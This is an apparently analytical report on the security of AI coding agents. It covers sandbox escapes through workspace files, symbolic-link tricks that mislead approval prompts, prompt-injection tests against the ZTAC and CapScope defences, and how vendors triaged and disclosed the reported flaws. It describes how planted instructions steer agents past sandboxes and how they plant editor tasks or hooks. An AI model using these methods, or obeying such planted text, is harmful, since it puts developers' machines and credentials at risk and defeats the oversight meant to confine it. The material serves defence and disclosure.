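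On Linux, if a protected settings file doesn't exist, Claude Code's built-in sandbox puts an empty read-only placeholder in its place while a command runs. This addresses the kind of gap that Anthropic closed in version 2.1.2. Before then, code inside the sandbox could create a missing settings file. If a session ends abruptly, the placeholders can stay behind and prevent Claude Code from saving the user's permission choices.

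### Allowing by default and denying by default

A sandbox that denies by default permits only the actions on a list. A sandbox that allows by default permits everything except the actions on a list. If U is the set of all possible actions and L is the list, then:

- deny by default: permitted = L
- allow by default: permitted = U − L

A sandbox that denies by default blocks any action missing from its list of permitted actions, so an omission makes something useful fail and the developer soon notices. If the sandbox instead allows by default, a dangerous action missing from its list of blocked actions stays available, and perhaps nobody notices until an attacker uses it. Every feature that the operating system gains also adds actions that the list may omit.

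Rashidi describes a study of how often such lists fail. The researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them, and tested the proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. The lists covered shell commands rather than a sandbox's permissions, but either can fail because of a single omission.

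By default, the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code deny writes outside the workspace but allow every write inside it except to listed paths. Most project files that can later cause code to run are inside the workspace, so they are protected from writes only if someone has listed them. Both sandboxes also let commands read almost any file on the computer by default, and in Claude Code this includes credential files.

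### Seven escapes in four products

In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven ways for an agent to get around its restrictions in Codex, Cursor, Antigravity and Gemini CLI. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent usually needed only to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or accept as safe, and seldom had to defeat the sandbox itself.

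The researchers divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers:

- direct execution, meaning what the agent's process can run;
- workspace writes, meaning which files the agent can create or change;
- host trust, meaning what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

An operating-system sandbox can enforce rules on direct execution and workspace writes. Host trust depends on the editor, Git and other outside readers, which the sandbox doesn't confine. The researchers sort the causes of the seven escapes into four failure modes:

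| Failure mode | Findings | Products |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allowed by default, and its list of blocked system features was incomplete | 1 | Antigravity |
| The agent could write workspace files that outside programs treated as configuration or code | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) |
| The harness approved a command by its name, although its options could make it harmful | 1 | Codex |
| The agent could reach a privileged background service outside the sandbox | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI |

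A sandbox that denied by default would have addressed the first failure mode. It wouldn't have prevented the four escapes through workspace files, because the agent wrote only where it had permission to write. The background service was Docker's, which has broad access to the computer, so an agent that can send it requests can use it to do things the agent isn't allowed to do directly. The vendors have fixed all the flaws except the two in Antigravity, which Google considered hard to exploit and hadn't patched when The Next Web reported on the series.

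Cohen and colleagues recommend that outside programs run under the same policy as the agent where possible, and that products record whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. An editor could then refuse to start a task that the agent had written, even if the file wasn't on any list. Pillar sells a product that tracks which programs read an agent's files, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the advice does address programs that the agent's sandbox can't restrict. Following it would require changes to the editor and other outside programs that read the files, as well as to the agent.

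### What Claude Code and Codex currently confine

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the file-write tool follows the permission rules instead, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Even with the sandbox on, whether the agent can change the editor's tasks through the file-write tool therefore depends on the permission rules.

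For shell commands, the sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings, the .vscode and .idea editor folders, Git's hooks and configuration, and any shell startup files in the project. It also blocks files that would make the project's top folder look like a Git repository's internal folder. Users can't exempt any of these paths individually. To remove the protection, they have to turn off all the sandbox's limits on files.

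A command can still run outside the sandbox. If it fails inside, the agent may ask to run it again without the restrictions. In auto mode, the classifier decides whether to allow this. If the user has already allowed that command, the second attempt needs no prompt. If the sandbox can't start, because required software is missing, for example, Claude Code runs commands unconfined unless the user has configured it to exit.

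Users can also permanently exempt particular commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that some of these commands, including one of Docker's tools, act on files in the workspace, so the agent could write a file and then use the exempted command to run it outside the sandbox.

Codex runs every command in a sandbox from the start, but its default read-only folders don't include .vscode. OpenAI's newer permission profiles, still in beta in July 2026, let users make other folders read-only. OpenAI's example protects .devcontainer, the folder that defines a project's development container, and a developer could add .vscode the same way. If the operating system can't enforce a profile, Codex doesn't run the command.

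OpenAI also acknowledges the limit that Pillar demonstrated. In its documentation, it tells users to treat writes to scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shell startup files as sensitive, because other tools or users may later run them outside the sandbox.

### When a name leads to a different file

A list of protected paths identifies files by name, but the same name can lead to different files at different times. Suppose an agent asks to write to a file in a folder called docs. The harness checks the path and allows the write. Before the write takes place, another process replaces docs with a symbolic link, which is a name that points to another location. The write then goes to that location, which the harness did not check.

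This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, which security researchers have known about in filesystems for decades. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that coding agents reintroduce the flaw in many places, since an attacker can steer the agent into creating the misleading names.

A check that relies on a name can be wrong even if nothing changes afterwards. Git recognises a repository by the files inside a folder, not the folder's name, so a rule about .git doesn't cover every folder that Git will accept. Editors recognise Python virtual environments in a similar way. Checking a command's name can also miss what its options do, as in Pillar's Codex finding.

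Approvals have the same weakness. The user approves a request that names a file, but the agent may be able to change which file that name refers to before using the approval. In the flaw that Wiz found in six assistants, the project already contained a link, and the prompt showed the link's name rather than the file it pointed to.

### Checking the file instead of its name

Commey proposes a system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), designed for cases where an attacker already controls the agent completely. The agent runs in a sandbox, the cell, where it can't open workspace files, start programs or use the network. It can only send requests to a separate program, the broker, which carries out those a policy permits.

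When the agent asks to write a file, the broker takes these steps:

1. It checks the request's digital signature, so one agent can't pose as another or reuse an old request.
2. It follows any links to find the file that the write would really change.
3. It compares that file's path with the policy, ignoring differences in capital letters, and then allows the write, refuses it or holds it for approval.
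4. It opens the path one folder at a time, refusing any link it meets, and writes the file there.
5. It records the decision and the outcome in a signed log.

For a read, the broker also confirms that the file it opened has the same internal number as the file it checked. An approval covers one request for one file, works once and expires after ten minutes. The reviewer sees the file's real path, even if the agent used another name for it.

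The policy blocks all direct writes to .git. It requires approval for writes to CI workflows, shell scripts, and the settings folders of editors and agents. For repositories and virtual environments, the rules protect the files that other programs use to recognise them, so renaming the folder doesn't help an attacker. When the agent needs to run a program, the broker starts it in a Seatbelt sandbox generated from the same rules. The program can't request approval, so the sandbox blocks everything the broker would have held for review.

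Commey tested ZTAC against 74 scripted attacks, including recreations of ten published incidents. Eight of the 74 were handoff attacks, which plant a file for an outside program to run later. After each handoff attack, except those using editor tasks or agent hooks, the test did what a developer would do next, such as running Git in the affected folder. Editor tasks and agent hooks need an open editor, so the test only checked whether the malicious content was in the file.

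| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Handoff attacks that succeeded (of 8) | Ordinary operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 74 | 8 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 8 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list plus a command sandbox | 56 | 8 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 0 | 43 | 4 |

The command sandbox stopped ten more attacks than the list alone but none of the handoff attacks. This result is the best experimental support for Pillar's argument, although real products are probably less vulnerable than it suggests. Commey modelled the sandbox on those of deployed agents but left the whole workspace writable, while Claude Code and Codex make some folders read-only. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, should stop a shell command from planting an editor task.

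In both of ZTAC's failures, the attack disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted web address. ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for review, including five of the eight handoff attacks. These 14 counted as contained because no reviewer approved them. When Commey removed the approval step, so that sensitive requests went ahead, 18 more attacks succeeded. So ZTAC still depends on someone reading the prompt and refusing, which Anthropic's paid testers seldom did.

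The delays are too small for a developer waiting for a language model's reply to notice. A request that does no work takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk to prevent anyone from replaying the request. Starting Python takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0.

The disruption to useful work is larger. The 46 ordinary operations triggered eight approval prompts, about one for every six operations. Three of the seven workflows failed. One created a virtual environment, one ran a build that started another process, and one used a form of Git commit that ZTAC doesn't support. ZTAC forbids programs from starting other programs so that nothing can change the workspace while the broker handles a request. Build tools constantly start other programs, so many real projects couldn't use the prototype as it stands.

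The evidence is also limited because Commey used one small Python project and didn't connect ZTAC to an existing coding agent. The prototype runs only on macOS. A Linux version would be harder to build because Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting a process's access to files, grants access to whole folders and can't exclude particular files inside them.

Commey found and fixed eight flaws in ZTAC during the work. Seven were mismatches between a name and the thing it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved a request to read a harmless certificate through a link, but the agent pointed the link at a file of secrets before using the approval. ZTAC was built specifically to prevent such mistakes, so products with other priorities probably contain more of them.

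### Giving each agent only what its task needs

ZTAC still needs a list of dangerous files. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which instead lists what the current task requires. In effect, CapScope denies writes by default inside the workspace too.

Before the agent reads any project file, CapScope makes a separate call to a language model, giving it the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed upper limit on the files and commands the agent can use. An instruction planted in a file can't raise that limit, because the agent reads the file only after the limit is set.

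The limit consists of capabilities, each of which pairs a kind of action (reading, writing or executing) with a condition on its target. The harness stores them where the model can't change them. If Σ is the set of capabilities that an agent holds, the harness carries out a tool call t with inputs a only if

there is a capability (e, φ) in Σ such that t is an action of kind e and φ(a) is true.

A capability might, for example, allow an agent to write only to paths inside the project's source folder. When an agent passes part of the job to another agent, the harness gives the new agent its own set of capabilities, each of which must fall within the upper limit.

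Many attacks on coding agents use a type of action that some part of the task requires. Suppose that, to fix a failing test, one agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. The test output contains a planted instruction to replace a security key in an ordinary source file. A list of protected paths wouldn't include that file, and a single policy for the whole task would have to allow source edits. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the test output has no write permission, so the harness refuses the change.

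The researchers tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted instructions in the README, the project's instruction file for agents, a skill file, a source code comment and the test output. The instructions asked for plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's utilities. Four agents handled each repair, all using the model qwen3.5-flash. The researchers ran every combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs.

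| Rules | Runs in which the attack succeeded (of 75) | Successful repairs (of 75) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One general list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The general list made almost no difference because the planted actions looked like normal project work. CapScope blocked most planted actions but didn't make the model harder to fool. The model attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness blocked all but three of those attempts. All three came through the project's instruction file, which an agent normally reads at the start. Planted text can still succeed when an agent's permissions are wider than its job requires, or when it influences which permissions the agent passes on.

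CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents and took more than twice as long on average. Two of its seven failures occurred because the initial prediction omitted a necessary write permission. In two others, the agent running the tests found the right fix, but the fix never reached the agent allowed to make it. The other three failed runs fixed the bug but reached the time limit. Much of the delay seems to come from agents repeating refused actions. An interactive user could stop those attempts early, but the experiment didn't include one.

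None of these attacks specifically involved a file for an outside program to run. CapScope should help against that kind of attack, since a bug fix rarely requires permission to write to .vscode. However, its checks on commands are less complete than its checks on the file-write tool, because they determine which program a command starts but not every file that program then changes. A permitted test run also executes the project's own code. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that CapScope still needs a sandbox around the process.

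The two studies complement each other. Commey used scripts to test whether the barriers hold when the attacker controls everything the agent does, while Bouras and colleagues used a real model that sometimes ignored the planted text. Neither system has been tested on long projects with many dependencies, where it would be harder to predict which permissions the agent needs and harder to work under a ban on starting processes.

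### Following one malicious task through each design

Simpler arrangements can also prevent some later execution. The table shows what happens under each design when planted text causes an agent to write an editor task that starts when the folder opens, as in Kiro. It assumes that the developer has already trusted the folder.

| Design | The agent's write | The next time the developer opens the folder | Outcome |
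|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with a fully writable workspace | Succeeds | The task runs with the developer's privileges | Postponed |
| Read-only .vscode folder | Fails | There is no malicious task | Stopped |
| Disposable container or virtual machine that shares the real project folder | Succeeds, and changes the real folder | The task runs on the developer's computer | Postponed |
| Container in which the editor also runs its tasks | Succeeds | The task runs inside the container | Confined |
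| Container with a copy of the project, from which the developer takes only a reviewed diff | Changes only the copy | The task runs only if the reviewer accepted it | Stopped if the reviewer rejects it |
| ZTAC | Waits for approval, or fails if a program attempts it | The task runs only if the reviewer approved the write | Stopped if the reviewer refuses |
| CapScope | Fails unless the agent has permission to write there | The task runs only if that permission existed | Stopped in most tasks |

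Making a folder read-only is the simplest way to stop the attack without relying on a reviewer, but the restriction has to apply to every tool. Claude Code's sandbox protects .vscode from shell commands but not from the file-write tool, so the user also needs a rule that denies such edits. Codex users have to add .vscode to their profile. The protection covers only the listed folders, so a build script elsewhere in the project would still be writable.

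A container confines processes but shares the computer's kernel, so it is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine, which has its own. Rashidi notes that a 2024 flaw in runc, the software beneath many container systems, let a specially made container reach the host's files. But neither protects against the editor task if it shares the real project folder, because the agent can write the task there without escaping. Anthropic warns that any arrangement with a writable project folder still lets the agent change the code in it. Deleting the container afterwards removes the agent's other files but leaves the malicious task in place.

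Running the editor's tasks inside the container limits the damage because a malicious task can reach only what is there, though that may include credentials. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available inside, including Codex's own credentials.

Exporting a diff, a list of changes to the project's files, gives the best protection of the simpler designs. The agent works on a separate copy, and the developer reviews the diff outside the container and applies it to the real project only after accepting it. No program on the developer's computer can act on the file before the review, unlike with the review screens in Kiro and VS Code. OpenAI also recommends a patch-based workflow for Codex, though mainly because it makes changes easier to isolate and undo.

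A Git diff leaves out Git's hooks, its configuration and usually the virtual environment. If the agent works in a disposable copy of the project and the developer imports only the diff, those files stay in the copy and are deleted with it. This protection is lost if the developer copies the whole folder back or lets a tool synchronise it automatically.

The editor task would normally appear in the diff, but a tired reviewer could still accept it. An automatic check could flag any diff that touches an execution-sensitive path or adds a symbolic link. This check is more reliable here than in a file-write tool, because the agent can't alter the diff after the developer exports it. It would still depend on a complete list of sensitive paths. The filesystem that Zhong and colleagues propose offers a similar review without a container. According to Commey, it stages the agent's changes so that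 the user can inspect or undo them.

Build scripts and tests remain a problem in all these designs, because the agent often has a good reason to edit them and the developer intends to run them. Commey concedes that no path rule can determine whether such a change is safe. But the developer can run the build and tests in the container before the diff leaves it, so that a malicious build step can reach only the container's files and network. If the developer instead accepts the diff and then builds on the main computer, the same step runs with all the developer's privileges.

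## How do vendors judge, fix and publish reports?

Vendors added many of these protections after outside researchers reported flaws. But before fixing anything, a vendor must agree that the reported behaviour is a flaw, and vendors have reached opposite conclusions about very similar reports.

### From a report to a public record

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed date. The report goes to the vendor's security team or to a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Someone then triages it by trying to reproduce the problem, rating its severity and deciding whether it falls within the vendor's threat model, the set of attacks the vendor intends to defend against. A report can be closed at this stage. On HackerOne, it is marked "informative" if it contains useful information but doesn't call for a fix, and "not applicable"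 if it doesn't describe a valid security problem.

If the vendor accepts the report, it writes and releases a fix, and may also request or assign a CVE number. The CVE programme authorises organisations to assign these numbers for particular products, and large vendors often assign them for their own. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12958 (GCVE-0-2026-12958)* (2026) shows that Amazon assigned the number for a flaw in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon reserved the number early on 23 June 2026 and published the record that afternoon, three minutes after the time printed on AWS's bulletin. GitHub assigned the number for a similar flaw in Cursor, according to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026). A vendor that assigns its own numbers has considerable influence over whether its flaws get a public record, although a researcher can dispute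 a refusal through the CVE programme.

Reaching the right team can take weeks. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes a 2025 report about planted text that Copilot picked up automatically from a project and sometimes followed. Tenable first contacted GitHub on 9 July, but GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it couldn't use. Four weeks later, Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat's newly public code included instructions to report flaws to Microsoft. Microsoft opened a case the same day and asked for screenshots or a video, but Tenable didn't see the request until September. Microsoft gave its decision on 3 October, 86 days after the first contact.

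A vendor's first verdict can also be wrong. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that the security company Cato Networks reported to Cursor on 19 February. Cursor rejected both four days later because its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers. Cato then wrote directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports. Cursor fixed both flaws, which received CVE numbers and critical severity scores of 9.8 out of 10.

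### Six vendors and one flaw

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, offers the best comparison of vendors because the security company reported the same basic flaw to six of them within a month. A project could contain a link that looked like an ordinary file, and the agent would follow it and write to a file elsewhere on the computer without first showing the user the real destination.

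| Vendor and product | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | CVE | Outcome by 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | 27 May | 83 | CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed |
| Google, Antigravity | 26 February | 22 May | 85 | Google was still deciding | Fixed |
| Cursor | 27 February | 5 June | 98 | CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed |
| Augment | 14 February | No fix | Open for 144 | None | Acknowledged on 24 February |
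| Cognition, Windsurf | 2 March | No fix | Open for 128 | None | Acknowledged on 23 June |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 14 February | Disputed | Not applicable | None | Rejected on 15 February |

Cursor was probably the fastest of the three vendors that fixed the flaw, although Wiz's date for the fix makes it look the slowest. Wiz gives that date as 5 June, 98 days after its report, but that is when the flaw got its CVE number. Wiz also lists the fix as part of version 3.0, which Ravia says Cursor released on 2 April, 34 days after Wiz's report. One of Cato's two flaws has the same CVE number, and Cato had reported it eight days before Wiz did, so Cursor took 42 days from the first report it is known to have received. Cato learned only on 1 June that version 3.0 had included the fix for this flaw.

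The public record of Cursor's flaw appeared on 25 June, 84 days after the release of version 3.0. AWS published its bulletin 27 days after its fix. AWS's delay mattered less because, as AWS told Wiz, the affected component updates itself unless the customer's network prevents it.

The six products failed in slightly different ways. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote the file first and then offered to undo the change, and Augment didn't ask at all. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked first, but their prompts showed the link's name instead of its destination. The vendors of those three could at least argue that the user had agreed to the write.

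### Did the user consent?

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report, concluding that the attack was outside its threat model because the user had agreed twice. A user has to confirm that they trust a folder before starting a session in it. In Wiz's scenario, the user had done so and had then approved the particular edit.

Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names a settings file in the project but the write goes to the file that controls who can log in to the computer, the user has not approved that write. In Wiz's test, Claude Code's reasoning had identified the target file as a shell configuration file, but the prompt showed only the harmless-looking name.

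Anthropic's position has advantages. A hostile project can harm a user in many ways, including through its build scripts, and no vendor can promise safety to someone who runs a stranger's code. With a firm boundary, users know which decision matters, and the security team can concentrate on attacks that work without the user's agreement. Anthropic also applies the boundary fairly consistently. GCVE (2026) lists another flaw involving links, in which Claude Code wrote outside the workspace without asking the user. That flaw received a CVE (CVE-2026-39861), and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.64.

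But CVE-2026-39861 also shows that trusting the folder isn't enough by itself, since Anthropic treated the write as a flaw when no prompt appeared. The argument must therefore rest mainly on the user's approval of the individual edit, which was based on a misleading name. Trust in a folder is also a poor basis for a write outside it, because the user was asked about the project and not the rest of the home directory.

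In November, another researcher made a similar point about Claude Code's extension for VS Code. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news report based on two security sites, says that the extension's approval prompt still hid a symbolic link's real destination in version 2.1.322. Anthropic reportedly replied that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details it showed weren't part of the security control. The researcher asked why the extension requested approval for such links if opening the folder already meant trusting them. A link can also arrive after the user has trusted the folder, for example if an attacker takes over a colleague's account and adds one to a shared repository.

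Wiz's position is harder to apply to Tenable's case. Microsoft declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability because it considered workspace trust the right protection, and said it wouldn't release a fix. In Tenable's demonstration, the planted text got Copilot to run a script that came with the project. Some of the steps needed the user's approval, and Tenable objected that a user might approve them too quickly, not that the prompts misdescribed them. Workspace trust is also meant to cover running the project's code. Microsoft therefore has a reasonable defence by Wiz's standard of accurate information, at least for the steps that the user saw.

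Accurate prompts have limits too. Few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command, and a prompt can't list everything a script will do. It can show where a link leads, because the harness can look up the destination just before asking, but the harness must then make sure the link doesn't change before the write.

A fair division would make the vendor responsible for errors in its approval prompt and the user responsible for approving an accurate one. By that rule, the behaviour Wiz reported in Claude Code was a flaw, and most of Tenable's case was not. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers the flaw that Wiz found and another in which a malicious project could run commands after the user had trusted it. AWS went further than the rule requires by giving the second flaw a CVE, even though it says the attack depends on the user's trust.

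Wiz also says that most of the other vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but this supports its case less than it seems to. Three of the six had fixed it by July. One of them was AWS, whose product had written the file before asking, so only Google and Cursor had clearly accepted that a prompt with the wrong file name is a flaw.

### When did Claude Code's warning appear?

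Wiz wrote that recent versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.173, followed links to their real destination and warned the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic at first declined to say whether Wiz's report had led to the change. On 7 July, the day before publication, it told Wiz that the refusal had been an automatic reply from its triage system. It said that, after an internal review, it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report.

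The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Neither Anthropic's changelog for 5 February nor *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.32*, a copy of the release notes, mentions such a warning. Release notes often omit small changes, so this doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong. However, Wiz lists version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, apparently the version it tested. If so, the warning existed by then but didn't appear in Wiz's test, perhaps because it covered only some files.

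A third account puts a related change between those two versions. *SymJack* (Utevsky, 2026), from the security company Adversa AI, describes how a misleading link could make an approved file copy overwrite an agent's own settings. Anthropic rejected that report too, citing a rule that excluded links used to get around permission prompts. Utevsky read the rule as covering developers' own shortcuts, not links planted by an attacker, but conceded both readings were defensible. Utevsky then found that version 2.1.129 displayed warnings that 2.1.128 had not.

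These accounts can all be true, because Anthropic's statement concerns the prompt for edits made with the file-write tool, while Utevsky tested copies made through the shell. Even in 2.1.129, Utevsky found the protection incomplete. For some sensitive files outside the project, the only hint of the real location was in the wording of a secondary option, which a user who chose the default could easily miss.

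### Similar reports, different verdicts

Vendors gave other researchers a similar mixture of answers. Along with the Kiro tasks flaw, Kalendarov and colleagues reported that four products on Windows could run a program planted in the project folder instead of one installed on the computer. The table also includes Adversa AI's reports and the two Antigravity flaws that Cohen and colleagues found.

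| Product | Reported by | Vendor's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor CLI | Cymulate | Closed as informative after eight days | A malicious program in the folder lacks an "attack vector" |
| Codex desktop app | Cymulate | Closed as not applicable after eight days | Anyone able to replace Git already has access |
| Copilot CLI | Cymulate | Paid a bounty, lowered the severity and promised no fix | None published |
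| Gemini CLI | Cymulate | Accepted as valid, with no patch by early June | None published |
| Antigravity (two flaws) | Pillar Security | Accepted, but downgraded | Hard to exploit |
| Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | Adversa AI | Declined | The user approves the action, so is attacking themselves |
| Cursor CLI | Adversa AI | Closed as a duplicate | Another researcher had reported the mishandling of links |
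| Codex CLI | Adversa AI | Closed as a false positive | Theoretical, and the user approves the copy |

Cursor's first reason is hard to accept for its command-line product. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, planted text could get the agent to create the malicious program itself, without an approval prompt, and Cursor would run it after a restart. The attacker therefore didn't need earlier access to the computer. The researchers sent a rebuttal and received no answer.

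OpenAI's reason is better, but it overlooks that developers usually download projects from elsewhere. An attacker who can replace the installed copy of Git already controls the computer, but an attacker can put a file of the same name in a downloadable project without that control. OpenAI reviewed this objection and kept its decision. AWS took the opposite view in August, when it assigned CVE numbers for planted programs in Kiro.

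The Copilot CLI flaw worked before the user had seen the trust question, so GitHub couldn't rely on the user's consent. It still rated the flaw as low severity, closed the report as resolved and warned that the behaviour might not change immediately. GitHub doesn't publish low-severity reports, so users would have learned of this one only from the researchers.

Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid and praised the reports, but downgraded the findings because it judged the attacks less likely to happen. It considered them difficult because the user would have to trust a repository containing planted text or be deceived otherwise. One of the two involved an editor task that the agent wrote and the editor later ran, much like the Kiro flaw that AWS scored at 8.8. The two companies mostly differ over whether getting a model to follow planted instructions counts as an obstacle. Published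 success rates suggest that it is an obstacle for the best-defended models, but not for every agent. A vendor that downgrades a flaw for this reason should have figures for its own product, and Google gave none in its replies to Pillar.

Google also reached different conclusions about related flaws. On 22 May, it fixed the misleading prompt that Wiz had found in Antigravity. Four days later, Adversa AI reported that Google had refused to treat a misleading copy request in Antigravity's command-line version as a flaw. One attack used the file-write tool and the other a shell command, but in both the user approved a write without seeing where it would go.

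All of these accounts come from the researchers, who chose which parts of the vendors' replies to publish. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. They probably reported the vendors' verdicts accurately, because a vendor could easily contradict a false report, but the vendors may have given fuller reasons than the researchers published.

### What a quiet fix leaves out

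A fix protects people who install it even if the vendor never mentions it, but without a CVE, the tools that companies use to find vulnerable software have no entry to match. In July, two of the flaws that Cohen and colleagues had reported, one in Cursor and one in Codex, were still waiting for CVE numbers although both vendors had released fixes. Cursor's fix had been available for 109 days. The Codex flaw was a high-severity bug for which OpenAI had paid a bounty.

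A missing version number also makes it hard for administrators to know which releases to block. For copies of Claude Code that hide where a link leads, Anthropic's statement suggests that the first safe version is 2.1.32, Utevsky's tests suggest 2.1.129 and Wiz's observations suggest 2.1.173. Each may be right about a different prompt or file. Anthropic never accepted the reports as vulnerabilities, so it didn't publish a bulletin identifying which behaviour had changed and in which release.

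A notice should also list the products the fix covers. The record for Cursor's flaw lists the desktop editor before version 3.0. Adversa AI's attack worked on a version of Cursor's command-line agent dated 20 May, seven weeks after the release of 3.0. Cursor called the report a duplicate, but the desktop fix evidently hadn't blocked this attack in the command-line product. According to 송, Claude Code had the reverse problem, with a corrected prompt in the command-line version and the old one in the VS Code extension, installed more than 30 million times.

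Without a notice, users also have no reason to check whether an attacker got in before the update. In Wiz's attack, for instance, an attacker could add a login key to the user's account, and installing the fix doesn't remove it. Keeping quiet offers only a little protection against attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what the vendor changed.

### The case for fewer CVEs

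Vendors have good reasons not to give every fix a CVE. Each CVE creates work for the people who maintain scanners and for administrators, who have to decide whether it affects them. If most CVEs describe minor problems, administrators may start to skim them, much as users skim approval prompts. Since 2024, Linux kernel maintainers have assigned CVEs to almost any fix that might affect security. This produces thousands of CVEs a year, and many administrators have complained about the volume.

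The argument is stronger for coding agents because vendors may release several versions a week and many installations update themselves, so most users may already have the fix by the time a CVE appears. A strict rule could also discourage improvements, since a cautious company might put off adding a clearer warning if that meant admitting to a vulnerability in every earlier version. Anthropic described its own warning as hardening after an internal review, and vendors should be free to make such changes.

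The weak point is the vendor's decision about which flaws are serious. Vendors usually make it before anyone knows how an attacker might use a flaw, and they have an interest in a low rating. Cursor rejected two flaws that later scored 9.8, and Microsoft's first score for a Copilot bypass left out what an attacker could do afterwards. Most reports in the Black Hat Asia audit had no CVE, and those flaws were probably not all minor.

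A vendor can reserve CVEs for serious flaws and still disclose the rest in its release notes. One line could name the product, the first fixed version and the kind of file an attacker could have changed. This takes almost no effort and doesn't trigger vulnerability scanners. Such a line would have answered most of the questions about Claude Code's warning. The case for a CVE is much stronger when a flaw lets an outsider run code or write outside the workspace, because companies need to find every vulnerable copy, including those that don't update themselves.

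### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, takes some of these decisions away from vendors, but so far only in a narrow set of cases. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and cover products that were already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must:

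- send an early warning within 24 hours;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Separate duties apply to severe security incidents.

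A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't meet that definition. On the public evidence, the act would not have required reports about GhostApproval or the Kiro tasks flaw, even if researchers had found them after 11 September.

The planted instruction file that Forever Security found in October is more of a borderline case. An attacker had apparently targeted a real machine, but the company says it blocked the package before any code ran. It is also debatable whether Codex has a vulnerability if it follows a file it is designed to follow. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for attacks a vendor has placed outside its threat model. Regulators or courts may have to decide whether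 the definition still applies when a user has given approval.

The act's wider requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and affect quiet fixes more directly. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer will have to publish a description of the vulnerability, the affected products, the impact, the severity and advice for users. It may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update. The requirement doesn't mention CVE numbers, so a vendor could meet it with a clear bulletin. It also has no general exemption for low-severity flaws, which would make a policy like GitHub's difficult to keep in the EU. But it applies only to vulnerabilities the manufacturer has fixed, so a vendor that closes a report as intended behaviour and changes nothing would not have to publish anything under it.

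## What must users do besides installing the patch?

For the Kiro tasks flaw, AWS advised users to upgrade but gave no clean-up steps. After the update, Kiro prompts the user before its agent writes to an execution-sensitive path. AWS doesn't mention any search for files the agent wrote under the old version, so a task planted before the update could still start when the developer next opened the folder.

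### What an update leaves behind

If the developer committed a planted file, updating colleagues' editors doesn't remove it from their copies of the project. Reverting the commit on the main branch leaves the file in other branches and in any copy a colleague hasn't updated.

The period to check begins when the developer first used the product, which may be long before the vendor published the bulletin. Kiro, for example, came out in July 2025, and the flaw affects every version before 0.11. A developer who installed it at launch and updated only when the bulletin appeared would have more than ten months of projects to check.

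Most people who check will probably find nothing, since no public investigation has confirmed an attack that used this flaw from start to finish. But a developer with two or three projects can read the relevant files in a few minutes, and a company can search for them with a script.

### An order of work

The order matters, because some ways of looking for a planted file also run it.

1. Find every installed copy, including editor extensions, command-line tools, and copies on remote machines or in container images. These often update separately. In August 2026, AWS listed different affected versions for Kiro's editor and its command-line tool, so a current version of one says nothing about the other.
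2. Close the affected projects, update each copy and confirm the version it reports.
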